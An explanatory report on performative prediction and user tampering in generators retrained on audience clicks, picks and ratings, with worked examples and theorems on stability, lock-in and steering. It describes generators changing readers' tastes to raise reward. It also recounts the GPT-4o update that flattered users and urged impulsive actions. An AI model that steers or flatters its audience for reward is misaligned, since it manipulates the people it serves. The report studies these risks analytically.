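# Performative prediction and user tampering in creative generators trained on audience response

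## How a generator is trained on audience response, and what can move

A creative generator is a machine-learning model that writes, draws or composes content for an audience. Some developers train such models on how audiences responded to earlier output, using clicks, ratings, choices among drafts or reading time. People's responses depend on their taste, which can shift with what they read and watch. A generator may therefore learn what its audience already likes, or it may help to create the tastes it later learns from. Most of the relevant theory, under the names performative prediction and user tampering, concerns models that predict an outcome or rank existing items. Applied to generators, it bears on which ways of training lead to content that changes how the audience responds, and which lead to content that follows tastes the audience would have had anyway.

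The idea that a prediction can alter its own outcome is about a century old. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would disturb the economy it forecast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, proved that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) brought the idea into machine learning.

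### The loop

For example, a reader might ask a story generator on a reading site for a story about two sisters who inherit a lighthouse. The model writes four openings, and the reader picks one and either finishes the story or gives up halfway. The site records the pick and the page where the reader stopped. After some weeks, engineers fit a new version of the model to these records and deploy it, and readers' responses to its drafts become the next batch of records. In this literature, "retraining" means the whole repeated cycle of fitting a model to the data collected under the last deployed version and deploying the result.

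Image generators already supply data of this kind. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, which offers four images for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged images, so a model trained on JourneyDB is trained on images that users chose.

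Their model of the loop is short. The current generator $p_t$ produces $K$ drafts. Each draft $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, which stands for how well it suits the reader's taste, and the reader picks it with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r(x)}$. The number $\tau$ sets the sharpness of choice: near zero the reader picks at random, and at high values the best draft nearly always wins. (Ferbach and colleagues fix $\tau$ at 1.) The selected drafts, which they call curated data, make up a share $\eta$ of the next training set. The rest is reference data, content from outside the loop such as stories by human authors. If the new version fits this mixture perfectly, it writes $x$ with probability

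$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $H_t(x)$ is $K$ times the chance that $x$ wins against $K-1$ other drafts. A story that wins exactly its fair share has $H = 1$ and keeps its place.

An invented example shows how fast the output can shift. Suppose a generator ends half its stories happily and half sadly. It shows readers two drafts at a time and trains on the ones they pick, with no reference data. When readers see one of each, they pick the happy ending 73 times in 100. The share of stories that end happily rises to 62% after one round, 72% after two, 82% after three, 89% after four and 93% after five. The readers' preferences have not changed, and they would still pick the sad ending 27 times in 100 when shown one of each.

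### What the training rewards

The records from the reading site can be used to train a model on quite different objectives. The calculation above used the simplest, imitation, which treats the drafts readers picked as examples of good writing and makes the model more likely to produce them. This method uses no numerical reward and discards the rejected drafts.

Even so, imitation is close to reward maximisation. Ferbach and colleagues show that when readers choose among a very large number of drafts, one round of imitation multiplies the probability of a story $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$, up to a normalising constant. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train language models on preferences, maximises reward minus a penalty of strength $\delta$ for departing from the starting model. Its solution multiplies the starting probabilities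 by $e^{r(x)/\delta}$. The two agree when $\delta = 1/t$, so each extra round of imitation has the same effect as weakening the penalty. This argument assumes that $r$ is fixed. If readers' tastes change between rounds, the exponent becomes a sum of rewards from different rounds, which may not match what readers like in any one of them.

A developer can also maximise the immediate response directly. For advertising text, *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the objective as

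$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim G_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\text{ctr}(y)],$$

the average click-through rate of the text $y$ that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes for an item $x$. What the same person clicks on next week appears nowhere in the formula.

Meta has put an objective of this kind into a product. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which wording drew more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write text that scored highly. In a randomised test with 34,849 US advertisers over ten weeks of 2024, advertisers given the resulting model, AdLlama, had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those given an imitation model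 (p = 0.03). The imitation model had learned from rewrites that a larger language model and hired writers produced to Meta's instructions, so the test compares training on a firm's idea of good copy with training on the audience's clicks. It provides little evidence about training a model to imitate outputs that the audience liked.

In systems like this, the generator trains against a stand-in for the audience. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) goes further by training a simulator of user feedback on logs of 636 million likes, shares, dislikes and other reactions from 2.5 million users, then freezing it and using it to guide reinforcement learning. The simulator stays fixed while the generator trains, so changes in the real audience reach the generator only when someone collects fresh logs.

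The remaining objective is response summed over time, which credits a story with what readers do later as well as with their immediate reaction. The sum is usually $r_0 + d\,r_1 + d^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, makes later responses count for less. At $d = 0$, only the immediate response counts. When $d$ is near 1, a story that loses some readers tonight can still score well if the ones who stay read more over the next month. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw a causal path in which what a system shows now affects a person's later interests, and those interests affect later engagement. Changing a person's taste can therefore raise the total, and they use the term "user tampering" for a learned policy that exploits this.

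This can happen even if no algorithm plans ahead, because staff can do the planning. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a company's strategic deployment of models as "human-driven RL". One small example is the company Inkitt, which runs A/B tests on the plots of romance novels and rewrites them where readers lose interest, sometimes hundreds of times, according to a Bloomberg profile relayed by the newsletter AI Sidequest (*Issue #54*). Whether such a process counts as maximising immediate or summed response depends on which numbers the staff watch, and for how long.

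### Writing the catalogue instead of choosing from it

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a recommender as a filter that selects items for users from what content creators supply. A ranker that maximises clicks can therefore do no better than the most clickable existing item. A generator is not limited to existing items, so it can compose a story to produce a particular response, with a cliffhanger on every page if that keeps people reading, and can tailor the story to an individual reader. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, list the unrestricted output space of generative models among the sources of new risks.

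The training data differ too, and this may matter more. When a ranker stops showing an item, the item stays in the catalogue, and a later version can show it again. In the generator's update rule, the new probability of a story is its old probability times a factor. With no reference data, a story whose probability has fallen to zero stays at zero, however much readers would have liked it, because they never see it and so cannot pick it.

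A generator that constantly writes new items may still drive users' interests to an extreme. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study users whose interest in an item becomes extreme if the system keeps serving it. They argue that a recommender can rule this out only if its pool of items grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to be served endlessly. But an "item" in their analysis can also be a category of items, so a thousand new stories with the same kind of ending count as one item served a thousand times.

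Recommenders and generators are also merging. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes recommenders that edit existing items or generate new ones. In Meta's tool, the model writes variants, the advertiser selects up to five (and may edit them first), the delivery system favours those that perform best, and users click or scroll past. The advertiser therefore picks the drafts, but success is measured by users' responses.

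### What can move

The mix of content can change as the loop repeats, and so can the audience's taste. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two in recommenders, using "filter bubble" for a narrow selection of content and "echo chamber" for a change in the user's own interest. In the endings example, only the mix of content changed.

A change in who makes up the audience can look like a change in taste. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and alienate moderates. The outlet's records show growing enthusiasm for such articles, though perhaps no individual has changed their mind. Distinguishing a change in audience from a change in taste requires data that follow the same people over time.

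To let taste move as well, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add an equation to the loop. Reduced to one dimension, it reads

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}.$$

Here $w$ is taste, on a scale from −1 (sad endings) to 1 (happy endings), $\bar\varphi$ is the average ending of the new version's stories on the same scale, and $\rho$ is the rate at which exposure moves taste. In this example, the readers start at $w = 0.25$ with $\tau = 2$, which again gives the 73-in-100 preference for happy endings. The first version of the generator writes sad endings nine times out of ten.

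If $\rho$ is zero, the share of happy endings climbs from 10% to 14%, then 20%, and eventually approaches 100%. This is tracking, in which the generator settles on native taste, the taste its audience would have without it. The lopsided start only delays this. Tracking does not guarantee variety, since readers with only a moderate preference for happy endings eventually get almost nothing but happy endings.

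If $\rho$ is 0.1 and nothing else changes, the share of happy endings rises to about 20% by the fourth round, then falls towards zero because the steady supply of sad stories has carried the readers' taste past the midpoint. Readers who at first chose the happy ending 73 times in 100 end up choosing the sad one 98 times in 100. If the first version had split its endings evenly, the same readers would have ended up preferring happy endings just as strongly. This is lock-in, where the generator and the readers' taste settle together at a point determined by where they started. Nobody intended this outcome, and the training objective was imitation throughout.

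Much of that result's extremity comes from the equation, which has no term pulling readers back towards their native taste. For almost any $\rho$ above zero, these readers end at one extreme or the other. An audience that had other books to read, and whose tastes tended to return to where they started, might behave quite differently.

Steering is the outcome in which the generator changes taste because the change raises its reward. Suppose that readers with a settled love of tragedy visit the site twice as often as everyone else, and that training rewards visits summed over a year. A generator that presses tragedies on readers who do not yet want them loses picks this month and gains visits later. If training arrives at that policy because of the later visits, it has produced steering. The end state can look exactly like lock-in on sad endings, so the difference lies in why the generator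 got there. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" more broadly, for lowering a model's loss by moving the data instead of fitting them. Some cases of lock-in would qualify.)

### Exploiting an audience without changing it

A generator may do harm without changing anyone's taste if it finds a weakness the audience already had. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this in part to an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the main signal that had held flattery in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Small A/B tests before the launch had looked good because the users who tried the model liked it. In this report's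 terms, this is tracking, because the model moved towards a leaning that users already had.

Withdrawing a model undoes a change in the model but not a change in its audience. OpenAI began to roll back the update within days, which removed the problem if users' preferences had not changed. If the flattery had made users want more of it, they would have rated the older model lower when it returned, and those ratings could have been used in the next round of training. OpenAI gives no evidence on whether anything like this happened.

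The direct test of whether a generator changes people's taste is to have the same people rate a fixed set of stories before and after months of using it, and to compare them with a group that never used it. The loop's logs can't replace this test because both content and taste can vary in them. The AdLlama trial measured nothing like this, so its extra clicks could reflect a better fit to existing taste or a change in taste.

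In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. That may well curb flattery that people enjoy today and regret later. But it also moves the training objective towards response summed over time, and a change in the users themselves can raise that score.

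## What stability and optimality mean when the model writes the content

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other version would have suited the responses in its own logs better, which a developer with those logs can check. A model is performatively optimal if no other version would do better once each version's readers had adjusted to it, which is harder to determine. In general, neither property implies the other.

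### Data that depend on the model

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a generator and $z$ one record in its logs, such as a prompt, the drafts and the reader's pick. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for each $\theta$, the distribution of records $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that appears once that version is live. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ scores the version on a record, with lower scores better, so a developer who thinks in rewards can use minus the reward. The performative risk is a version's average loss on the records that it brings about:

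$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A performatively optimal version $\theta_O$ minimises this quantity. A performatively stable version $\theta_S$ satisfies

$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where the records stay fixed at those of $\theta_S$ while the model varies. Retraining a stable version on its own logs gives the same version back.

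Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one version's data are enough to check that it is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how the audience would respond to every other version. For example, a site that has only published gentle horror has no data on readers who have grown used to strong horror.

Perdomo and colleagues had predictors in mind, such as a bank's model of who will repay a loan, where the records describe applicants. A generator's records contain its own writing, so $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ changes with $\theta$ even when nobody's taste does. This allows some odd stable points. Under imitation with no reference data, for instance, a version that writes only sad endings is stable even if readers prefer happy ones, because they never see a happy ending to pick.

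Under imitation, a generator can also be optimal just by writing the same story every time. The usual imitation loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the picked draft. If every draft is the same, that probability is 1, so the performative risk is as low as it can be, whatever the story. For a generator, optimality is informative only when the loss reflects how the audience responded.

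### When retraining converges

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex in $\theta$ with curvature at least $\gamma$, so that each dataset has one sharply defined best fit. It must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the change in a record (and, in their version, by at most $M$ times the change in $\theta$). And the distribution map must be $\varepsilon$-sensitive:

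$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

where $W_1$, the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/M$, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and after $k$ rounds

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_S\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon M}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_S\rVert.$$

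Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, and moving the data by one unit moves the refitted model by at most $M/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two starting versions of the model by at most $\varepsilon M/\gamma$, which is below 1.

If any one of the conditions is missing, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that has no curvature, $M z\theta$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and data $z=\varepsilon\theta$. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In another of their examples, the data change abruptly as the model changes. In a story version of this example, readers want a style at full strength until its intensity passes the midpoint, and then want none of it. Retraining alternates between full strength and none, and no version of the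 model is stable.

A stable point exists even under strong feedback if the data respond continuously, the loss is convex and the parameters stay within bounds, but it may be very hard to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the search is PPAD-hard once $\varepsilon M/\gamma$ is clearly above 1. Nobody knows an efficient method for PPAD-hard problems, which include computing Nash equilibria. This hardness result concerns worst cases, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves convergence under much stronger feedback for some regularised or normalised models.

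Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer serve several versions at random. They show that if a training method has no regret (over time, its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight), then an even mixture of the versions it produced is approximately stable for any distribution map. For the readers who switch at the midpoint, a stable mixture is two nearly identical versions, one just below the midpoint and one just above, each served half the time. The result holds for every possible audience, including one that the generator has changed completely, so a developer can't use it to determine whether taste has moved.

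How far apart are stable and optimal versions? If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in a record, Perdomo and colleagues show that

$$\lVert\theta_O-\theta_S\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

When the audience barely responds to the model, the two nearly coincide.

### A generator with one dial

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, puts numbers on the difference. A generator sets one number $\theta$, the intensity of a style, from 0 to 1. Readers' native taste for that style is $z_0$, and exposure moves their taste to

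$$z = (1-\varepsilon)z_0 + \varepsilon\theta.$$

The reward is $-(\theta-z)^2/2 + cz$, where $\theta$ is the intensity of the style and $z$ is the reader's taste. Readers respond best when the intensity matches their taste. The constant $c$ allows readers with some tastes to engage more than others, and when $c$ is above zero, readers who like the strong style read more.

A developer who retrains on the latest logs treats $z$ as given. The term $cz$ then doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out and the best fit is $\theta = z$. Each round multiplies the distance from native taste, $z_0$, by $\varepsilon$, so retraining settles at $z_0$, which is tracking. With $z_0=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a generator that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.6, 0.45, 0.375 and on towards 0.3.

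To find the optimum, substitute the formula for $z$ into the reward before maximising. The result is

$$\theta_O = z_0 + \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

With $c=0.1$ this is 0.5. Taste moves to 0.4, and the reward rises from 0.030 to 0.035.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into a part from fitting current data and a part from changing the data. Here, raising the intensity from 0.3 to 0.5 raises risk by 0.020 because the content fits readers' current taste less well, and lowers it by 0.025 because their taste shifts. Retraining would undo the move. Readers' taste is 0.4 after the move, so retraining on their logs would set the intensity to 0.4. The next round would set it to 0.35, and the generator would drift back to 0.3.

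The optimum departs from native taste only if taste moves ($\varepsilon > 0$) and some tastes pay better ($c \neq 0$). If either is missing, optimal and stable versions are the same. If both are present, the departure grows quickly with $\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Where retraining settles | Optimal intensity | Taste under the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
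| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1 | wherever it started | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $\varepsilon=1$, taste follows the content entirely. Every $\theta$ is then stable, and the starting version determines where readers end up, which is called lock-in. Just below 1, the generator still moves toward native taste, but so slowly that a developer might not notice. At $\varepsilon=0.99$, it needs 69 rounds to halve the distance.

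The distance bound is of little use here. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is 0.95 and the true distance is 0.2, on a dial that runs from 0 to 1.

### Stable points that are as bad as possible

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can be vacuous. In its example, the data are $z=\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-M\theta z + \gamma\theta^2/2$, so the performative risk is $(\gamma/2-\varepsilon M)\theta^2$. The only stable point is $\theta=0$. If $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2M)$ and $\gamma/M$, retraining converges to that point even though it has the highest performative risk of any model. The gap between that point and the optimum grows without limit as the allowed range of $\theta$ widens.

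With $\gamma=M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$, a generator that starts at $\theta=1$ earns the developer a reward of 0.25. Each round of retraining fits the previous round's readers perfectly, but as $\theta$ moves to 0.75 and then 0.56, the reward falls to 0.14, then 0.08, and on towards zero.

"Worse" here means worse for whoever deploys the model. The readers in this example have no leaning of their own, so the generator leaves them unchanged at $\theta=0$, while the optimum pushes them to one end of the scale. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed. The comparison can mislead for a generator, because the stable point may be the one that preserves readers' native taste.

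They also show when the optimum is easy to reach. The performative risk is guaranteed to be convex if $\varepsilon\le\gamma/(2M)$ and a condition they call mixture dominance holds, which requires that data from a blend of two models be no harder to score well on than a blend of the two models' data. For maps in which the model shifts the data in proportion to $\theta$, the risk can be convex however strong the feedback. The style dial has such a map, and its performative risk is convex at every $\varepsilon$. A team would therefore reach the steering optimum without any theory of its audience if it nudged the dial, waited for readers to settle and kept whatever raised the reward.

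### Audiences that are easier to please

The dial example needed a reason for some tastes to pay better. Ordinary squared error can supply one by itself, as Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. Suppose each reader wants either a sad ending, coded $-1/2$, or a happy one, coded $1/2$, and let $p$ be the average. The expected squared error of a generator that sets its tone to $\theta$ is

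$$(\theta-p)^2 + \left(\tfrac14-p^2\right).$$

The last term measures how divided the audience is, and it is zero when everyone wants the same thing. A model that can influence its audience can therefore lower its error by making people's preferences more alike.

Suppose 60% of readers want happy endings at first ($p=0.1$), and exposure pulls $p$ towards $\theta$ as on the style dial, with $\varepsilon=0.4$. Plain retraining keeps $\theta$ at 0.1 and doesn't change what readers want. By Tsoy and colleagues' formula, the optimal tone is 0.3. This is happier than readers want, and exposure to it raises the share who want happy endings to 68%. The error falls from 0.240 to 0.232. When $\varepsilon$ is a half or more, the optimal tone is always an extreme. All of this can happen without anyone at the developer preferring readers who want happy endings to readers who want sad ones.

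The comparison changes when readers tire of what they get. If exposure pushes $p$ away from $\theta$ with the same strength, 54.3% of readers want happy endings once plain retraining settles, compared with 54.7% under the optimal policy. Plain retraining therefore moves the audience slightly further from its original 60%.

Retraining can also amplify a taste. In a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, exposure adds to the native leaning instead of displacing part of it. Suppose a reader chooses the happy ending with probability $1/2+\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is the native leaning and $\varepsilon\theta$ is the effect of exposure. The stable point is then $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, retraining settles with 64.3% of readers choosing happy endings, compared with 60% without the generator. So the stable point on the style dial tracks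 native taste cleanly because that example assumes content and native taste compete for a fixed total, and stable points don't do this in general.

Tsoy and colleagues also consider a different timing, in which readers respond before their tastes have adapted. A developer who counts only one round then does best by matching current taste, since changing it brings no gain within that round. If the developer counts two rounds, it is better to accept a worse first round to shift readers' tastes before the second. The analysis covers only yes-or-no outcomes and linear responses, though they expect the pull towards uniform audiences to appear more widely.

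### When taste carries over

In all these models except Tsoy and colleagues', deploying the same version always produces the same data. But readers remember what they have read, so the audience for a second month of horror is different from the audience for the first. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, $d_t = \text{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$, so that the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model. The counterpart of a stable point is a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where the distribution no longer changes while that model is deployed and the model is the best fit to it.

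Retraining converges to such a pair if $\varepsilon(1+M/\gamma)<1$, where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the response both to the model and to the previous data. This condition is stricter than the earlier one, and when $\gamma=M$ it lowers the limit on $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 1/2. Brown and colleagues use a case in which the outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$ to show that the stricter limit is necessary. Each round multiplies the gap between successive models by $2\varepsilon$, so the models diverge when $\varepsilon>1/2$.

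One of their examples is gradual adjustment, $d_t=(1-\rho)d_{t-1}+\rho\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. On the style dial with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=0.1$, each round closes a tenth of the gap between current taste and the taste that the current style would eventually produce. Retraining still ends at native taste, but halving the distance takes about 14 rounds instead of one. The convergence condition fails because nine-tenths of each round's taste carries over, so the condition's bound on $\varepsilon$ can't be below 0.9. The condition is designed to guarantee convergence even for the worst-case map, so retraining can still converge when a slow-moving audience violates it.

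The endings example used an equation from Wei and colleagues that produced lock-in. That equation is the same rule with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)=\theta$, where $\varepsilon=1$.

Brown and colleagues define the optimum by long-run loss, which is a model's loss once the population has settled in response to it. The optimum on the dial is again 0.5, but the gain now comes late. A developer who jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 sees the reward drop from 0.030 to 0.013 in the first round. The reward doesn't pass 0.030 until round 14, so a developer who relied on a ten-round trial would reject the steering version. Its total reward catches up with the tracking generator's in round 40.

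Short trials can also mislead about convergence. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applications with three groups that adapted at different speeds. Accuracy levelled off well before successive models stopped changing, except when applicants responded most strongly. Flat engagement figures are therefore weak evidence that retraining has converged.

### Where the assumptions strain

A language model's loss isn't convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex. Strong convexity can fail even for much simpler models. Farina and Perdomo note that squared loss and log loss (the loss used in imitation) are generally convex but not strongly convex at every record.

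Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty to the loss, which restores the missing curvature. Developers of language models already use something similar when they penalise departures from the starting model. But the penalty also changes where retraining settles. Suppose the style dial has a penalty of $\delta(\theta-\theta_0)^2/2$, with $\delta=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a starting version at $\theta_0=0.9$. Retraining then converges faster than before, but it settles at 0.6 while readers' taste moves to 0.45, so the model no longer tracks their taste.

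The assumption that sensitivity is small and smooth is even harder to defend. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Their main objection is to thresholds. In Wisconsin's public schools, students whose predicted score falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A reading site that puts every story above some score on its front page would create a similar jump, because a tiny change in a story could change how many people read it.

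Their alternative, a randomised mixture of models, requires a convex loss but no smoothness in the audience. With $d$ parameters, it needs about $d\log(1/a)$ deployments to reach accuracy $a$, and no method can do much better at high accuracy on the worst audiences. They remark that a large platform might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. For a generator with billions of parameters, the guarantee is therefore useful only if a few numbers, like the style dial, can represent the whole model.

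The dial also hides a problem with how the theorems measure change in a model, which is by the distance between parameter vectors. Reordering a network's neurons can move its parameters a long way without changing its output. If the generator always writes its most probable next word, a small change in the parameters can also change a whole story. Sampling words at random makes such changes less abrupt, because the probabilities change smoothly even when a different word becomes the most probable. Measuring the distance between the distributions of stories that two versions write would be more sensible, but the proofs would then need a loss that is strongly convex in that measure.

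Even with a suitable measure, someone would have to estimate $\varepsilon$. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that a population follows a fixed transition map, let alone measure how sensitive the map is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional on the world's response being mild enough. Researchers could estimate $\varepsilon$ roughly by giving randomly chosen groups of readers different versions and testing the same readers' taste over a long period.

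## The view that retraining finds tastes the model did not create

Retraining might lead to native taste even if nobody can measure how sensitive an audience is to the model. On this view, people's responses reflect some tastes the model did not create, and repeated fitting brings these out while the model's early mistakes fade. Ferbach and colleagues prove a result of this kind for generators whose audience has fixed tastes. Moritz Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* allows the model to influence responses very strongly, but most of its theorems concern predictors and apply only partly to generators.

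### How picking reweights the output

In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, the generator writes $K$ drafts independently, and readers pick one by the Luce choice rule, a standard model from psychology. A draft's chance of being picked is its $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all $K$ drafts.

A story $x$ can win from any of the $K$ positions, and all positions are equally likely. The chance that $x$ is the winner is therefore $K$ times the chance that it appears in one given position and wins from there. If the next model trains only on the picks and fits them perfectly, then

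$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right],$$

where the average runs over the other $K-1$ drafts. The bracketed average is the factor $H_t(x)$ from the update rule with no reference data.

When $K$ is large, the sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the generator's average value of $e^r$, whichever drafts happen to appear. The two $K$s cancel, leaving

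$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

This is an exponential tilt: each story's probability grows in proportion to $e^{r(x)}$, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The tilt explains why $t$ rounds of imitation match preference training with a penalty of $\delta=1/t$. Preference training maximizes the average reward minus $\delta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_0$, which measures how far the new model departs from the starting one. Up to a constant, this objective equals $-\delta$ times the divergence of the new model from a distribution proportional to $p_0(x)e^{r(x)/\delta}$, so it is highest when the model matches that distribution. At $\delta=1/t$, $t$ tilts produce the same distribution.

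The match is exact only with an unlimited number of drafts. With $K$ drafts, one round can multiply a story's probability by at most $K$, and usually by much less. In the endings example, where readers choose the happy ending 73% of the time, the first round raises the share of happy endings from 50% to 62% with two drafts, to 68% with four, and to 73% with an unlimited number. Showing fewer drafts has an effect similar to a heavier penalty.

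### Why the reward rises, and where it stops

Let $w(x)=e^{r(x)}$ be the weight that a draft carries in the reader's choice. After one tilt, the average weight is $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, which can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[w] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w] + \frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}(w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}.$$

For a finite number of drafts, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\text{Var}_{p_t}(w)/e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model's output can reach. The variance matters because a reader who likes all the drafts equally picks at random, which doesn't move the mix in any particular direction. With unlimited drafts and weights of 1 for sad endings and 2.72 for happy ones, an even split gains 0.40 in one round. A generator that already ends 98% of its stories happily gains only 0.02.

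The average weight can't rise above $e^{r_*}$, so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing, and so must the variance. Retraining leaves a generator unchanged only if readers like everything it writes equally, and Wei and colleagues find the same condition when they hold preferences fixed. Many generators meet it, and the starting model determines which of them the loop reaches. If the first model gives the best-liked stories any positive probability, their share never falls, and the loop converges to

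$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{\mathbb{P}_0(r=r_*)} \quad\text{if } r(x)=r_*, \qquad p_*(x)=0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

The loop therefore ends with the best-liked stories that the first model could write, in the first model's proportions. If readers like weddings and reunions equally, and the first model wrote three weddings for every reunion, the last model will too. The final mix depends partly on the first model, even when readers' tastes never change.

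Real readers don't all share one reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random variation between and within readers around a common reward, and they reach the same kind of limit. They also show that an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can replace this limit with one that shares no stories with it. For example, if wedding stories have a reward of 1.00 and reunion stories 0.98, the loop ends with only wedding stories, and swapping the two numbers makes it end with only reunion stories.

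A small error in measuring taste has little effect over a few rounds, but over hundreds it can determine what the generator writes. With a gap of 0.02 and unlimited drafts, for example, the ratio of weddings to reunions doubles only every 35 rounds.

### An experiment with a fixed audience

Ferbach and colleagues tested their result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of these photographs. An image classifier stood in for the audience, and each image's reward was 5 times the probability that the classifier assigned to "airplane". In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and the team selected 2,500 of them by the Luce rule and retrained the generator on those. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes and the average reward rose steadily.

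The overall score for realism and variety worsened sharply, which the team attributes mostly to the unequal mix of classes. Precision, which measures how realistic the individual images are, went up, so the collapse didn't come from a general loss of image quality.

In another test, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its top class. The classes still became more unequal, with similar results in three runs, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, readers who choose the clearest of four stories might gradually fill a site with the genres that are easiest to write clearly.

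Both experiments show that the selection effect persists despite imperfect training on limited data. They provide no evidence that people's tastes stay fixed, because the classifier never changed.

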